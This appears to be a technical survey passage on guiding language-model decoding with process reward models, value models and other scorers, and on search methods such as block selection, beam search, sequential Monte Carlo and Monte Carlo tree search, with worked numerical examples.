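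A language model can also judge each step against written criteria. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a step can count as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as it is accurate, easy to verify and a logical approach. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad, even if it is right. The label therefore reflects the judge's interpretation of the criteria. Judging requires no completions, so it is practical for conversations where a completion would require a real user.

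The judge's reliability depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model with 32 billion parameters to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. Human checkers agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50 runs. A stronger model then relabeled 500 samples by the same criteria. The two models' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, whose usefulness is partly a matter of opinion.

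*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared the sources and found that PRMs trained on labels from sampled completions did worse than those trained on judges' or human labels. The paper then kept only the solutions where the completions and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of 860,000. A PRM trained on this subset was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as good as one trained on the judge's labels. But the three PRMs performed almost equally when choosing the best of several complete solutions. Tests of error-finding favour labels that measure correctness, so these results do not show which PRM would best predict where a search should go next.

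Newer methods try to avoid these sources of labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from final-answer labels alone and updates the reward model during reinforcement learning. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds chains of symbolic reasoning in which each step includes its supporting facts, rule and conclusion, so a program can check whether the step is valid. The PRM must still transfer what it learns to ordinary prose.

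### A value model that needs no steps

Step labels are impractical for reasoning models. A response from a DeepSeek reasoning model typically contains hundreds of line breaks, many of which fall in the middle of a thought. If a response had 300 lines and each needed eight completions, labelling it would take 2,400 completions, whereas Wang and colleagues use only four per response.

The researchers started with 94,000 mathematics problems and removed those that were ambiguous, unsolvable or hard to check automatically, which left 50,000. For each problem, they sampled 14 solutions from four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each solution at four random points and used the smallest model to generate one completion from each cut. This gave 56 completions per problem, or 2.8 million in total. They then dropped the problems that had no correct completions, about 10%,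 which left 2.5 million examples from 45,000 problems.

The larger models add variety to the openings. The smallest model writes all the completions, so the target is always the chance that this model will finish correctly. The paper says the cuts favour early positions, where the outcome is harder to predict. But its formula makes the probability of a cut at position i proportional to √i, which would put about 65% of the cuts in the second half of the solution if i is counted from the start.

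Every completion gets one of three labels: correct, incorrect, or incomplete if it exceeds the length limit of 16,384 tokens. The value model is a copy of the smallest model with a new output layer that gives a probability for each label. Training minimises the cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens of the completion:

Loss = −(1/|z|) Σ_h log f(κ | x, y, z^h)

Here x is the problem, y is the partial solution before the cut, z is the completion, |z| is its length in tokens, z^h is its first h tokens, κ is the correct label, and f is the probability the model gives to that label. The loss covers many positions in the completion, because the smallest model wrote everything that follows each of them. It leaves out the positions before the cut, where a larger model may have written the next tokens.

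At decoding time, the value is the predicted probability of "correct". As in CD-FUDGE, every position is labeled with the outcome of one complete text, but the model predicts a category instead of fitting a number by squared error. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which classification led to better decisions. Training took 24 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, not counting the generation of more than 30 billion tokens of data.

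The value model can fail to detect a serious error in a coherent argument. In one competition problem, a child moves the first digit of a four-digit number out from under a square root sign. A block of reasoning based on misreading this as moving the digit to the end of the number still received a value of 0.337, while a more obviously confused answer to another problem received 0.009. Some of the 0.337 may be justified, since later reasoning can correct a misreading.

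The value model may also be less accurate when it guides other models. Its advantage over majority vote shrank when it guided a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the larger model's reasoning differs from the value model's training data. They recommend training new value models on completions from models of similar ability to the one being guided.

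### The model's own judgement

A system without a trained scorer can prompt the base model to rate its own partial solutions, as Yao and colleagues did with GPT-4. The prompt contains the problem, the steps so far and an instruction, and a program converts the model's verdict into a number. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants: RAP, which uses the language model to predict both the next state of a problem and its reward, and MCTSr, which scores complete solutions by sampling the model's ratings repeatedly.

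Self-evaluation needs no training data, but it adds at least one model call for every node it rates. Averaging repeated ratings reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error the model makes both when generating text and when rating it, because every rating will contain the same mistake.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) moves this computation from decoding to training. It trains a PRM on the probabilities that a judge model assigns to its verdicts, without step labels or known answers. This is useful when nobody can check the final answer, but the PRM may also learn the judge's mistakes.

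### Comparing two models or two prompts

A pair of language models can contain a reward that nobody has written down. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

If one model is the optimally tuned version of another, the log of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by the tuning strength, equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. For a partial text s, the same calculation gives the soft value after s minus the soft value of the prompt. In the small tree at strength 2, tuning raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.518, so the score of B is 0.5 × log(0.518/0.4), or 0.13. The score of A is −0.11.

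Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, use this idea to guide a large model with two small ones. One small model has had preference training, and the other is the same model before that training. The score of a partial text is

log(π_tuned(s | x) / π_untuned(s | x))

If the two small models already exist, no further training is needed, but both must process every candidate. The small model's training rarely reaches the exact optimum, which limits the quality of the score. The score also reflects how well the small model is likely to do from that point, whereas the large model may recover from a poor start or fail after a good one. Ding and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of prospects for partial texts and as a reward for complete ones, so they rerank the finished candidates after the search.

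Pei and colleagues compare one model's predictions under two prompts, one of which has an added sentence describing an attribute, such as "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." For each possible next token, the method subtracts the log-probability under the plain prompt from the log-probability under the longer one. It multiplies the difference by a strength α and adds the result to the plain log-probability. A negative α steers away from the attribute. With α at −1, the bias measure fell from 0.201 to 0.157 on the task where the classifier had no effect. Asking the model directly to avoid stereotypes raised it to 0.254. The method tends to break down when α is above 2.5 or below −2.5, because the multiplication can make nonsensical tokens likely.

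### Unit tests, proof checkers and other outside checks

For some tasks, a program can check the output instead of predicting its quality. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. These checks need no training data, although someone must write the tests or state the theorem formally. Tests can miss errors on inputs they don't cover, and a proof can be valid even if the formal theorem doesn't match the intended one.

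Most checks of this kind apply only to finished work, and a pass or fail gives little information about how close a failed attempt came. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares a program that does nothing with one that contains all the right logic and a small syntax error. Both get a reward of 0, but the second is a much better place to continue. The system therefore also returns compiler errors, differences in output and running times, and a second language model turns these into suggestions for the next attempt.

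Some checks work on single steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds programs from predefined operations and checks each one against its declared input and output types. This catches every type error, but an operation can have the right types and still be the wrong choice. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm each step of a partial proof without determining whether the rest is provable.

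Running code can also be slow, so Ou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the best speedup that a line of revisions would reach. Only promising candidates then had to run. On the easiest level of KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors, the median speedup fell from 3.24 to 2.44 with this model. On the second level it barely changed, from 1.22 to 1.24. Ou and colleagues suggest that speedups are hard to predict and that the training data didn't match the search, because the model had learned from single chains of revisions while the search kept the best of several candidates at every round.

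Several systems combine signals. Wei and colleagues give the example of AlphaLLM, which uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward. Combining signals can protect against a failure in one of them, but the weights have to balance quantities with different meanings, such as the correctness of a step and the chance of eventual success.

| Signal | Text it can score | Training cost | Typical error |
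|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute classifier | Partial or complete, if trained on beginnings | Low where labelled texts exist | Misses subtle attributes when labels are few |
| Reward model | Complete; partial only as an approximation | Human comparisons and one training run | Judges a beginning as if it were the whole text |
| PPO value network | Partial | None beyond PPO itself | Unknown scale; fits only its own language model |
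| Prefix scorer | Partial or complete | Scored responses, plus base-model runs for CD-Q | Noisy targets (CD-FUDGE) or spreading errors (CD-Q) |
| PRM | Reasoning up to the end of a step | High with human labels, lower with completions or a judge | Confuses a correct step with a promising one |
| Token-level value model (Wang and colleagues) | Any partial or complete solution | Millions of completions and a large training run | Misses errors in coherent text; less accurate for other writers |
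| Self-evaluation | Any text that fits in a prompt | None | Repeats the base model's own mistakes |
| Comparison of two models | Partial or complete | None if the tuned pair exists | Reflects the small model's preferences and prospects |
| Comparison of two prompts | Each possible next token | None | Nonsensical text at high strength |
| Unit test or proof checker | Mostly complete work; some single steps | None, but someone must write the tests or formal statement | Incomplete tests; little information about near misses |

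## Searching forward in one pass: reweighting, blocks, beams and particles

The simplest guided methods score each partial text once and never revise the score based on the text's continuations. They differ in how many partial texts they keep at a time, how far they extend a text between scores, and whether they choose by rank or by random sampling. Most of the examples below use the small tree, where the chance of success is 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, and treat each token as a block.

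### Reweighting each token

Token reweighting keeps a single partial text. At each step, it multiplies the base probabilities by W, or by exp(λ × expected reward) in the version that Mudgal and colleagues use, and then draws the next token. It discards no generated text, but it needs a score for every candidate token at every step and can't undo an unlucky draw.

### Choosing the best of K blocks

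Block selection, which Mudgal and colleagues call blockwise best-of-K, lets the base model write freely for a while before the scorer intervenes.

1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the base model.
2. Score the partial text that each continuation produces.
3. Keep the one with the highest score and drop the rest.
4. Repeat from the end of the kept block until the text ends.

With K = 2 in the small tree, the program keeps B unless both draws are A, so it keeps B 64% of the time. It then finds b1 with probability 0.99 after B, or a2 with probability 0.75 after A. Overall, it succeeds 90.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for best-of-2 on complete texts. Both methods generate four tokens.

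The gap widens quickly with length. In the text with ten forks, where only the 0.4 branch is good at each fork, choosing the best of four blocks finds the good branch at one fork with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, and at all ten with probability 25%. Best-of-4 on complete texts succeeds about once in 2,400 attempts. Four choices at each of ten forks give 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, but the program generates only as many tokens as four complete texts contain.

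Block selection also lets a reader see the first block as soon as the program has chosen it, whereas best-of-N must finish all N responses before it can show anything. Mudgal and colleagues point out that this shorter wait matters for long outputs such as essays.

### How far block selection drifts

Choosing among blocks moves the output away from the base model, and there is a simple limit on how far. For complete texts, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

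KL(best-of-K ‖ π₀) ≤ log K − (K − 1)/K

To see where the formula comes from, line up all complete texts in order of reward along a scale from 0 to 1, and give each text a stretch as long as its base probability. A draw from the base model is then a uniformly random point on the scale. Best-of-K keeps the highest of K such points, which has density K v^(K−1) at position v. The divergence of that density from the uniform one is

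∫₀¹ K v^(K−1) log(K v^(K−1)) dv = log K − (K − 1)/K

Each text covers a stretch of points, and merging points into texts can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. Many earlier papers had treated it as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as K increases. In the small tree, best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.35 and a bound of 0.64. The bound is nearly exact when every text is so improbable that K draws almost never repeat one.

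With block selection, each block can add this much again:

KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) × average number of blocks

For K = 4, the bracket is 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.636 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). A 256-token response has eight blocks of 32 tokens, so the bound is about 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4 on complete responses. Best-of-N would need about 440 complete responses to reach a bound of 5.1. Comparing the two methods at the same K is misleading because block selection applies much more pressure.

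### How long a block should be

Short blocks let the program drop a bad continuation before generating many of its tokens. They also require more choices, which raises the bound on drift proportionally. With one token per block, the bound for the 256-token response is 163 nats. If the whole response is a single 256-token block, the program chooses only once, and the method is best-of-N.

Scores are also less informative for short blocks. Sixteen tokens seldom change the chance of success by much, so the differences between candidates' scores may mostly be errors. These errors don't average out, because a trained scorer gives the same text the same score every time. If it scores confident phrasing slightly higher, the program will select confident phrasing at every block, and the output will drift toward that phrasing without improving.

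Process reward models' scores are less reliable further from the end of a solution. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured how well a process reward model's scores tracked the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size while guiding a chatbot towards helpful and harmless replies. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate against the base model at the same divergence. However, they used the bound on the divergence instead of measuring the divergence itself, and the bound is loosest for small blocks. For example, if the base model gives one token a probability of 0.95, four draws will all be that token 81% of the time, so the scorer can't affect the choice. The comparison therefore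 probably exaggerates the drawback of small blocks. They didn't try blocks longer than 32 tokens because the saving over best-of-N would disappear.

Wang and colleagues tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on competition mathematics, and 4,096 worked best at all three budgets they tested. This is closer to Mudgal and colleagues' result than it looks, because the guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens. A typical solution therefore had about three blocks, and the program made only two choices before it was complete. A useful block has to be long enough for the candidates to differ in a way the scorer can detect, which may take thousands of tokens in a long chain of reasoning.

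### Keeping several beams

Block selection keeps only one partial text in each round, while beam search over blocks keeps several. Let N be the number of blocks the program samples per round (the budget), and w the number of branches per beam.

1. Sample N blocks from the prompt.
2. Score them and keep the best N/w partial texts.
3. Sample w new blocks from each kept text, which makes N blocks again.
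4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every kept text has ended, then return the one with the highest score or take a vote.

Setting w equal to N keeps only one text, which is block selection. Setting w to 1 keeps everything, which is plain independent sampling. (Wang and colleagues call w the beam width. In much other work, the width is the number of texts kept.)

The table shows a search with a budget of four blocks and two branches per beam, so two texts remain after each round. The letters stand for blocks of a mathematics solution, and the scores are invented.

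| Round | New blocks and scores | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P 0.62, Q 0.55, R 0.48, S 0.30 | P, Q | R, S |
| 2 | P1 0.70, P2 0.66, Q1 0.58, Q2 0.41 | P1, P2 | Q1, Q2 |
| 3 | P1a 0.81, P1b 0.35, P2a 0.74, P2b 0.77 | P1a, P2b | P1b, P2a |

The program wrote twelve blocks, the same number as in four complete three-block solutions. In the second round it dropped Q1, although Q1 scored higher than Q had and only 0.08 less than P2. From then on, every text in the search began with P.

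If the scores are exact, keeping a second beam slightly lowers the chance of success compared with block selection. With a budget of four in the small tree, at least one finished text earns the reward 99.2% of the time under block selection, 99.1% under beam search with two branches, and 98.7% under best-of-4. Block selection does best because it uses its whole second round on the better opening. A second beam protects against a scorer that ranks the openings wrongly.

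### Why beams converge, and how separate searches help

Keeping several beams often fails to give this protection, as in the table, because the beams can all come from one prefix. Branches from one prefix share everything before the fork, including the choice of approach and any mistake. If P contains a misreading of the problem, P1a and P2b probably both have the wrong answer, and a vote between them counts one mistake twice. A scorer that overrates P will tend to overrate its continuations too, so P's branches fill the beams and the alternatives are dropped. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* examined the trees that its beam searches produced and found that a single high-scoring step could make the whole tree collapse onto that path.

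Its remedy, diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), runs several searches that never compete with one another.

1. Sample N blocks from the prompt and divide them into N/w groups.
2. In each group, keep the block with the highest score.
3. Sample w continuations of each kept text, and keep the best one in each group.
4. Repeat step 3 until the texts end, then choose among the finished texts.

Suppose the first round of the example puts P and S in one group and Q and R in the other. The program again keeps P and Q. In the second round, P1 beats P2 and Q1 beats Q2, so Q1 survives. The search ends with one solution that begins with P and one that begins with Q.

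In the small tree, the chance that the two surviving openings differ is 46% with separate beams, compared with 35% with ordinary ones. But with separate beams, each choice is between two blocks instead of four. If P and Q had landed in the same group, the program would have dropped Q and kept R, which scored lower. If P is the only sound opening, the program wastes half of its remaining budget.

Wang and colleagues use a more general version in which each separate search can hold several beams. Hugging Face found DVTS better only at large budgets, but Wang and colleagues found it no worse at any budget. They suggest that the results differ because they combine the finished solutions by a weighted vote, whereas the earlier work returned the highest-scoring one.

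### Best-first search and A*

Beam search compares partial texts only with others from the same round. Best-first search keeps a list, called the frontier, of every partial text it has scored but not yet extended.

1. Put the prompt on the frontier.
2. Take the text with the highest score, whatever its length.
3. If it is finished, return it. Otherwise sample K continuations, score them and add them to the frontier.
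4. Repeat from step 2.

In the example, this program would extend P and then P1. If both continuations of P1 scored below 0.66, it would extend P2 next. It would return to Q only once every continuation left under P scored below 0.55.

Best-first search can go wrong when it compares long texts with short ones. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a process reward model's scores for the first 1,000 tokens of solutions with the actual success rate from those points, and found that the scores were too high. A best-first search with such a scorer can keep returning to short texts whose problems haven't appeared yet. Cinquin and colleagues found that it had an average accuracy of 46%, against 72% for beam search. They also tried to favour longer texts by multiplying the score by M − d, where M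 is the maximum depth and d is the depth of the text. As printed, the formula favours shorter texts instead. With M at 20, a score of 0.6 becomes 10.8 at depth 2 and 6.0 at depth 10.

A* search, a classic method from route planning, accounts for the part of the path already travelled as well as the part still to come. It extends the node with the lowest

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g is the cost of reaching s and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, the first finished path that A* takes from the frontier is the cheapest one.

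The program can find the most probable text in the small tree by scoring each token as the negative logarithm of its probability and searching for the lowest total. Then g is 0.51 for A and 0.92 for B, so greedy decoding wrongly picks A. The lowest-scoring next token adds 0.69 after A and 0.11 after B, so f is 1.20 for A and 1.02 for B. The program extends B, finds B-b1 with a total of 1.02, and stops without extending A.

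The same method can look for the most probable text under π* by subtracting r/β from the cost of each finished text. But h must then account for the highest reward still within reach, which is the hardest quantity to estimate from samples. A learned value function sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates, so the guarantee no longer holds. Wei and colleagues say that accurate, general-purpose estimates of this kind are hard to design for open-ended reasoning.

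Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid the estimate altogether. Their program uses Levin tree search, which extends the text with the lowest value of

cost(s) = depth(s) / π₀(s)

In the small tree the costs are 1.7 for A, 2.5 for B and 5.6 for B-b1, and every other finished text has a higher cost. The program therefore extends A, then B, and returns B-b1. If c is the lowest cost of any finished text, the program makes at most c extensions before it reaches a finished text. This is because every text it extends before then has a depth of at most c times its probability. The probabilities at the tips of the explored tree add up to at most 1, so the depths there add up to at most c.

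The search doesn't run a separate scorer, which reduces model calls but means it favours probable texts rather than good ones. The guarantee also weakens as texts get longer. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.4, the bound is 10/0.4¹⁰, or about 95,000 extensions. With a real vocabulary, the program can sample only a few continuations of each text, so the bound applies only to the finished texts in the sampled tree.

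### Copying and dropping by chance

Sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, also carries a fixed number of partial texts forward, but it chooses which ones to keep by weighted random draw. The partial texts are called particles.

1. Extend each of the N particles by one token or block from the base model.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to its new score divided by its previous one.
3. Draw N particles from this set with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Some texts get several copies and others vanish.
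4. Repeat until the texts end. In the last round, use exp(r/β) in place of the new score.

Zhao and colleagues use learned estimates of W as the scores, but this example uses exact values. Suppose 1,000 particles start at the root of the small tree at strength 2. About 600 go to A and 400 to B. W is 5.22 at the root, 4.19 after A and 6.75 after B, so the weights are 0.80 for A and 1.29 for B. The lottery leaves about 482 particles on A and 518 on B, the proportions that π* requires. After the second round, about 425 particles hold A-a2, 510 hold B-b1, and 65 hold one of the two failures.

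Errors in the intermediate scores partly cancel. Each score is the numerator of one weight and the denominator of the next, so the weights along any text multiply to exp(r/β) divided by the score of the prompt. A poor scorer therefore doesn't change the distribution the method approaches as N grows, but it increases the number of particles needed to get close. If the scorer gave every unfinished text the same score, no selection would happen until the last round, when the program would draw from N independent samples in proportion to exp(r/β).

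Zhao and colleagues also combine this method with token reweighting. The program draws each token from the reweighted distribution, so the weights on the partial outputs correct only for inconsistencies in the scorer's values. If those values are exact, the weights are all equal and resampling is unnecessary.

*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics with a process reward model. The method draws particles in proportion to the exponential of their current scores, without dividing by the previous ones. The scores therefore do not cancel, and a strong opening can receive extra copies at every later step. The stated target is the distribution of solutions in which every step is acceptable, which is not π*.

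Resampling can still reduce the variety of the particles. A standard measure of this variety is the effective sample size, 1/Σ wᵢ², where the wᵢ are the weights rescaled to sum to one. It equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one particle dominates. With four particles and weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 1.37, and the leading text gets 3.4 of the four places on average. Giannone and colleagues found that overconfident early scores cause this collapse, most severely when there are few particles.

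Their remedy acts in the first half of the search, whenever the effective sample size falls to half of N or below. It divides the scores by a temperature before taking exponentials:

Temperature = (N / effective sample size) × (1 − t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the last one. A quarter of the way through the search, the four particles above get a temperature of 2.92 × 0.75, or 2.19. The leading weight falls from 0.85 to 0.55, so the leading text gets 2.2 of the four places on average. A second technique samples one further step from each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by the score of that step, and then discards the step. Resampling then takes into account how each text might continue, but each particle requires extra text and scoring.

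### Finding one text or sampling from a distribution

Block selection, beam search, DVTS and best-first search all look for a text with a high score, as does A* when its cost includes the reward. Token reweighting is meant to reproduce the distribution π*, as is Zhao and colleagues' form of sequential Monte Carlo. In the small tree at strength 2, sequential Monte Carlo still returns a failure 6.5% of the time however many particles it uses, because π* gives failures that probability. Best-of-N with a perfect scorer drives the failure rate towards zero as N grows.

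The difference between searching for the highest score and sampling matters most when the scorer is imperfect. With a larger budget, a search can find higher-scoring texts, whether or not they are better. In a sampling method, the strength 1/β sets how strongly the output favors high scores, and a larger budget only brings the output closer to the chosen distribution. Puri and colleagues similarly argue that sampling is more robust to the scorer's errors, because the single best-scoring text is more sensitive to them than typical high-probability texts are. This argument doesn't cover what a program does with the samples afterwards. Giannone and colleagues, for example, use the same process reward model to guide the particles and to pick the final answer, so their last step is again a search for the highest score.

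## Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) revises the score of a partial text as it explores continuations, whereas beam search and the other one-pass methods keep the first score they give it. MCTS repeatedly walks from the root to the edge of the explored tree, scores one new node there, and uses the result to update the nodes along the path. The next walk follows the updated scores, so the search can leave an opening whose continuations score poorly and return to one it had passed over.

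PPO-MCTS, Liu and colleagues' version, uses a language model trained with PPO as the base model and scores the nodes with the value network left over from that training.

### The four stages

To choose one token, the program runs a fixed number of simulations, S. For every node s it stores a visit count N(s) and an average value V̄(s). For every token a that could follow s, it stores Q(s, a), the estimated value of choosing that token. In the formulas, s′ is the node that a leads to, and p(a | s) is the base model's probability for a. Each simulation has four stages:

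1. Select. Start at the root and move to the child with the highest score, then repeat from there until the walk reaches an unexplored node. The score is Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)).
2. Expand. Give that node k unexplored children, one for each of the k most probable next tokens.
3. Evaluate. Run the value network on the node to get V(s), or use the reward if the text is finished. Set N(s) to 1, and set V̄(s) and the Q of every new child to V(s).
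4. Back up. Return to the root, updating each node above the new one with these three rules:
   - Q(s, a) ← r + γ V̄(s′)
   - V̄(s) ← Σ N(s′) Q(s, a) / Σ N(s′), summed over the tokens a
   - N(s) ← N(s) + 1

Here r is the drift penalty for the token and γ is the discount factor, both carried over from PPO.

The second term of the selection score is an exploration bonus that favours probable tokens the search has rarely tried. A child's bonus shrinks when the search visits that child and grows slowly when the search visits its siblings. The constant c scales the bonus.

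After the last simulation, the program picks a token with probability proportional to N(s′)^(1/τ_d), where τ_d is a temperature. As τ_d approaches zero, it always picks the most visited child. Visit counts are more reliable than values here because one lucky evaluation can give a child a high value, but a child usually collects many visits only if its value stays high as the search continues. The chosen child becomes the new root, and the program can reuse the subtree below it.

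### Four simulations on the small tree

Suppose c is 1, there is no discount or penalty, and the value network is exact. It gives 0.66 for the root, 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. The program expands and evaluates the root before the first simulation, so the root starts with one visit, and A and B both start with a Q of 0.66.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Node reached | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
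| 1 | 0.66 + 0.6 × 1/1 = 1.26 | 0.66 + 0.4 × 1/1 = 1.06 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 1.414/2 = 0.92 | 0.66 + 0.4 × 1.414/1 = 1.23 | B | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 1.732/2 = 1.02 | 0.90 + 0.4 × 1.732/2 = 1.25 | B-b1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 2/2 = 1.10 | 1.00 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27 | B-b1 | 1 |

The first simulation goes to A because the base model prefers it. A's value is only 0.5, which lowers its Q, so the second simulation goes to B. The third passes through B, where b1 scores 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/1 = 1.80 and b2 scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/1 = 1.00, so it continues to b1. The text B-b1 receives a reward of 1, which raises the Q of b1, the average value of B and the Q of B to 1. In the fourth simulation, b1 scores 1 + 0.9 × 1.414/2 = 1.64, against 1.04 for b2, so the search reaches B-b1 again.

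B now has three visits and A has one. The program picks B 75% of the time when τ_d is 1 and always when τ_d is close to zero, whereas greedy decoding would have picked A.

A fifth simulation would go to B. The sixth would return to A, whose growing bonus would have raised its score to 1.23, against 1.20 for B.

A single evaluation of b1 raised the average for B from 0.9 to 1. Liu and colleagues describe V̄ as including the node's own evaluation, but their formula averages only over its children. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the more common rule, a running average of every evaluation made at or below the node. Under that rule, B would have had a value of 0.95 after the third simulation, and all four simulations would still have reached the same nodes.

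### What text requires

MCTS was developed for board games. The classic version evaluates a position with a playout, in which the program plays quick, often random moves to the end of the game and records who won. For text, a playout means writing the rest of the response. Liu and colleagues limited their chatbot to 256 tokens per reply and 20 simulations per token. A reply at those limits would need playouts totalling about 650,000 tokens, or about 5,000 evaluations with a value network. A single playout is also noisy, since after A it returns 0 or 1 where the value network gives 0.5. But playouts end in real rewards, so averaging many of them would expose a consistent error in the value network.

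If the program has access to the true reward, it can still use that reward to score finished texts. In experiments on tone and toxicity, Liu and colleagues used the value network even for finished texts, because the reward was also their measure of success.

The classic selection rule also needs changing. Wei and colleagues give it as Q + c√(ln N(s) / N(s′)), which makes the bonus infinite for any unvisited child, so the search must try every child once before it tries any child twice. With 50 candidate tokens and 50 simulations, it would never get past the next token. Multiplying the bonus by p(a | s) lets the search skip improbable tokens and go deeper.

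Ding and colleagues compared selection rules with and without these probabilities when guiding Llama 3 8B. A reward model that was not used in the search scored the results. With the probabilities, the average score rose from 3.89 to 4.57 for positive film reviews and from 1.63 to 2.12 for summaries. With GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, the score for reviews rose from 4.09 to 4.39, but the score for summaries fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

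Another change is to start an untried token's Q at its parent's value, which treats the token as average until the search evaluates it. Standard MCTS starts Q at zero. In the small tree, that would give B a score of 0.57 in the second simulation, against 0.92 for A, so the search would return to A. If it then found a2, all four simulations would go to A. The problem is worse after PPO, where Q can be in the tens while the bonus may be close to 1. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that starting Q at zero could suppress exploration so severely that the search turned into greedy decoding.

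The drift penalty also has to enter Q. In a board game only the final result counts, so a move is worth as much as the position it leads to. In PPO, each token's penalty counts as well. With β at 0.15, which Liu and colleagues used for tone, a token whose probability PPO has tripled adds a penalty of 0.16. A token that PPO has made less likely receives a bonus. The penalty compares the PPO-trained model with its starting point, so it doesn't measure how far the search moves from the PPO-trained model. The probabilities in the selection rule limit that movement.

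Finally, the search must stop at the end token, because the value network's output is meaningless for anything after it. When a simulation reaches a finished text, PPO-MCTS goes straight to the backup stage and counts the visit. The fourth simulation in the small tree therefore added no new information, but it raised the count for B from two to three. Ding and colleagues instead give a finished text a return of minus infinity, so the search never selects it again. This suits their method, which reranks finished candidates at the end and doesn't benefit from repeat visits.

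### Why visit counts stay near the base model

The selection rule looks like a heuristic, but *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that it approximately solves an optimisation problem much like the one behind π*. Suppose that a node has k children with n visits between them. Add one extra visit to each child to avoid dividing by zero, and let π̂(a) be the resulting share of visits:

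π̂(a) = (1 + N(s′)) / (k + n)

If √N(s) is replaced by √n, which ignores the node's own first visit, the selection score becomes

Q(s, a) + λ p(a | s) / π̂(a), where λ = c√n / (k + n)

Each simulation visits the child with the highest score, which lowers that child's bonus, so the scores tend to even out. Equal scores are exactly the condition for the maximum of

Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − λ KL(p ‖ π)

The visit shares therefore approximate the best compromise between high value and closeness to the base model.

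The drift penalty, λ, is roughly c/√n when n is large, so four times as many simulations halve it. If Q stayed at 0.5 for A and 1 for B, the ideal share for B would be 71% after 4 simulations, 89% after 100 and 99% after 10,000. More simulations therefore act like stronger guidance, whereas extra particles in sequential Monte Carlo only bring the output closer to a fixed target.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes a proposal to use the exact solution instead of the visit shares, which match it closely only after many simulations. In the small tree, B's visit share after four simulations is 67% with the extra visits, compared with the ideal 71%.

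The KL divergence here is in the opposite direction from the one in the objective for π*. KL(p ‖ π) grows without limit as π's probability for any token that the base model might write approaches zero, so every child on the list gets some visits given enough simulations.

Staying close to the base model can be a goal in itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) used base policies trained on human games of chess and Go. With a well-chosen c, MCTS played more strongly than the best existing models of human play and predicted people's moves more accurately. For text, the hope is that MCTS can similarly increase the reward without making the output less fluent.

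### Tokens, steps or whole solutions

A node can add one token or a longer piece of text. Feng and colleagues used single tokens for chatbot replies, with up to 50 children per node and a depth of 64. For GSM8K, each node added one line of reasoning, with up to 6 children and a depth of 8. Single tokens give the finest control, let the program list the most likely options exactly, and suit text that has no natural steps, but they make the tree deep.

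Treating each step as one move keeps the tree shallow, but no program can list every possible sentence. Feng and colleagues sample a few, drop the duplicates and keep that set fixed. If a good step has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, six samples will all miss it 53% of the time, and searching further below them can't add it. Fifty samples will all miss it only 0.5% of the time. In the Game of 24, where the first step often decides the outcome, raising the maximum number of children from 6 to 50 increased accuracy from 41.6% to 74.5%. On GSM8K, raising it from 6 to 10 made no difference.

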